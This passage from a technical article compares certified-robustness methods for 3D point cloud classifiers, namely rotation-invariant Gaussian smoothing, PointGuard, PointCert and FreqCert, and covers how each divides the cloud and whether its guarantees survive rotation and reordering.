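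In two dimensions, the average has a formula involving a Bessel function. In three dimensions, a program has to integrate numerically over the angles, and each certificate took an average of 6.3 seconds, compared with less than a millisecond for the ordinary formula. The program also estimates κ and the final share by sampling, so the permitted error of 0.1% has to cover three confidence bounds.

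### When the stronger certificate matters

The tight certificate can be much stronger than the orbit-based one when the noise is much larger than the object. In a planar example with σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and a cloud of norm 0.01, the orbit-based certificate allowed a change of scale that moved the points by 0.4 in total, and the tight one allowed 0.73. The gap shrank as the norm grew.

Real objects are far from that extreme. Schuchardt and Günnemann restricted their wider tests to σ ≤ 0.25 because accuracy was too low beyond that, so the average ModelNet40 norm was at least about 77 times σ. At that ratio, the part of an orbit within reach of the noise is almost flat. The orbits of shifts are exactly flat, and the tight certificate gains nothing for them. This may explain why it gains so little for rotation.

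To test this on classifiers, they displaced each object at random by 0.1 in total, rotated it by a chosen angle and checked whether the certificate of the original object covered the result. They used ModelNet40 and handwritten digits converted to planar point clouds, with 6 and 9 merged into one category. For σ = 0.1, the results were similar on both datasets:

- The ordinary certificate covered almost nothing once the rotation reached 2 degrees. Such a turn moves an average ModelNet40 cloud by about 0.5, while even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.32.
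- The orbit-based and tight certificates covered the same share at every angle. In further tests, this remained true up to 90 degrees.
- The tight certificate didn't cover a single sample that the orbit-based one missed.

These samples measure how much of the neighbourhood a certificate covers. They aren't attacks, and they aren't needed for the certificate to be valid.

Schuchardt and Günnemann did not derive tight certificates for reflection or reordering, though they thought their method might apply. In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues still listed stronger smoothing guarantees for equivariant models as future work. A tight certificate for reflection would probably add little, because a typical asymmetric object is much farther from its mirror image than the noise would move it.

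Reordering may offer a larger gain than rotation. With σ = 0.1, the noise is as large as the spacing between neighbouring points, so noisy points often swap places. A classifier that ignores order then has less information for telling X from X′, which a tight certificate could exploit. However, averaging over all orders instead of all rotations turns β into the permanent of a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix (a determinant without the minus signs), and no efficient exact method for computing permanents is known.

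### Counting altered points

A limit on total displacement does little to constrain an adversary who can insert or delete points, because the Frobenius distance isn't defined for clouds of different sizes. Moving just one point across an object of radius 1 can also produce a displacement of 2. Another family of methods therefore counts altered points and ignores how far they move. Each method classifies many small parts of the cloud and takes a majority vote, so an altered point can affect only the votes of the parts that contain it.

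By the argument for claim C, such a guarantee extends over the orbit if the vote is invariant. This requires an invariant base network and a way of dividing the cloud that doesn't depend on pose or order. The table assesses two such methods and FreqCert, which divides the cloud similarly but aims to certify displacement.

| Method | How it divides the cloud | Survives reordering | Survives rotation |
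|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | uniform random samples | yes | yes |
| PointCert | hash of each point's coordinates | yes | no |
| FreqCert | random samples weighted by graph frequency | the weights do, a single draw may not | the weights do, up to ties |

PointGuard, published by Liu, Jia and Gong in 2021, classifies many random samples of k points from an object and takes the majority label. Every set of k points is equally likely to be drawn, whatever the order of the points or the orientation of the object. If the base network is invariant, the label probabilities and the resulting probabilistic guarantee are therefore the same for every order and orientation.

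The guarantee weakens quickly as the samples get larger. For a cloud of 10,000 points and k = 256, a sample avoids 50 altered points only about 27% of the time. A certificate needs more than half of the samples to be free of altered points, even if the original vote was unanimous, so PointGuard can tolerate at most about 26 altered points with these settings.

### PointCert's deterministic division

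PointCert divides the points into m parts without random sampling. It writes each point's coordinates as a string, converts the string to a large number with the hash function MD5, and uses the remainder after dividing that number by m to assign the point to a part. Adding or deleting a point therefore changes only one part, and modifying a point changes at most two, the one it leaves and the one it enters.

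If the winning label has M₁ votes and the runner-up M₂, the label is safe for up to

t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂)/(2τ)⌋

altered points. Here τ is 1 if the adversary only adds or only deletes points and 2 if modifications are possible. M₂ counts as one higher if the fixed tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. For example, suppose 350 of 400 parts vote for "chair", 50 vote for "stool" and ties go to "chair". The adversary can modify 75 points, which changes at most 150 parts and leaves at worst a tie of 200 to 200. Zhang and colleagues proved that no larger number is possible without assumptions about the base network.

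On ModelNet40, with 10,000 points per object and 400 parts, PointCert's certified accuracy was 79% when the adversary could add, delete or modify up to 50 points in any combination. PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing, tuned to have similar accuracy without an attack, both scored 0%. Each part contains only about 25 points, so Zhang and colleagues trained the base network on parts. A network trained on whole objects gave weaker certificates.

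Raising m makes each altered point matter less, but the parts get smaller and harder to classify. This weakness showed in tests that removed thousands of points, where PointGuard stayed more accurate than PointCert because PointGuard's samples still contained 256 points.

Reordering a cloud doesn't change any point's coordinates or the part PointCert assigns it to, so the guarantee covers every order if the base network's output doesn't depend on order. Rotation changes the coordinates of nearly every point and moves most points to different parts. Even a rotation-invariant base network then receives different sets of points, so its votes may change. The rotated object will often get the same label, since the new division is about as good as the old one, but the original certificate doesn't guarantee this.

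Rotating the object to its principal axes before hashing would make matters worse, because the axes depend on every point. A single altered point could change all the coordinates, and so change how the whole cloud is divided. Centring and scaling the cloud before hashing creates the same problem, because one distant added point changes both the centroid and the scale. The program therefore has to hash the input coordinates unchanged and then normalize each part separately. For the same reason, PointGuard should normalize only after sampling.

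Two changes could extend PointCert to all rotations. The first is to hash each point's distance from a fixed origin, rounded to a few digits, because rotation about that origin leaves the distance unchanged. The second is to use a rotation-invariant base network. The certificate would remain deterministic, but it wouldn't cover shifts, and points whose distance is close to a rounding boundary would have to count as altered.

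The other is to run PointCert on many uniformly random rotations of the object and take the majority label. If more than half of all rotations give the label "chair" with a certificate for at least 50 points, then altering 50 points and rotating the object cannot change the overall majority. The program would have to estimate that share by sampling, so the guarantee would be probabilistic. PointCert's reported maximum is about half a second per object, so 1,000 rotations would take up to about eight minutes. Both designs need testing to measure their accuracy.

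### FreqCert

FreqCert again deals with limited displacement but still votes over parts. Zhou, Wang and Chen presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*. The program builds a graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, and gives a link of length d the weight exp(−d²). The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix act like waves on the object, ranging from smooth to rapidly varying. The program keeps the 128 smoothest and finds, for each point, the wave with the largest squared value there. It divides the waves into bands and draws one random part per band, favouring points whose strongest wave lies near the middle of the band.

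The links and weights depend only on distances, so rotation and reflection leave them unchanged and reordering only renumbers them. Squaring removes the arbitrary sign of each eigenvector. If two eigenvalues are equal, as can happen with symmetric objects, a solver may return different eigenvectors after reordering, which can change the strongest waves.

Apart from such ties, rotation and reordering don't change the sampling weights. They may change which parts are drawn, because the program draws only one per band. If a fixed random seed selects row numbers, reordering the file changes which points it selects. To extend a guarantee to every rotated and reordered copy of an object, the vote would have to cover many draws, with a confidence bound like PointGuard's.

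The guarantee for displacement alone is also open to doubt. Zhou and colleagues give a radius for stable parts that depends only on the number of waves, a gap between eigenvalues and the distance between each point's strongest wave and the centres of the bands. It doesn't account for how the base network's output changes when points are displaced. In PointCert, unaffected parts keep their labels because they contain exactly the same points as before. Under displacement, the adversary may move every point slightly, so even a part with the same members has different coordinates and may get a different label.

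The division can also change abruptly. If two points are almost equally far from a third, a tiny displacement can replace one link with another. Because short links have weights close to 1, this causes a large change in the graph. If two waves are almost equally strong at a point, a tiny displacement can move the point from one band to a distant one. The radius has no term for either near-tie. It can guarantee a label only under additional assumptions that exclude these cases and limit the base network's sensitivity. Anyone using a FreqCert certificate should check that the object and network satisfy these assumptions.

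In 2022, Schuchardt and Günnemann used Gaussian smoothing to certify displaced point clouds, together with all their rotations. The Gaussian proof allows any base network, including one whose neighbour lists and sampling steps change abruptly, as long as those steps run after the program adds the noise. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless argue that Gaussian smoothing is unreliable for point clouds because small movements can change neighbourhoods or trigger different preprocessing. They present FreqCert as, to their knowledge, the first certification framework for point clouds under continuous displacement, although the 2022 work came earlier.
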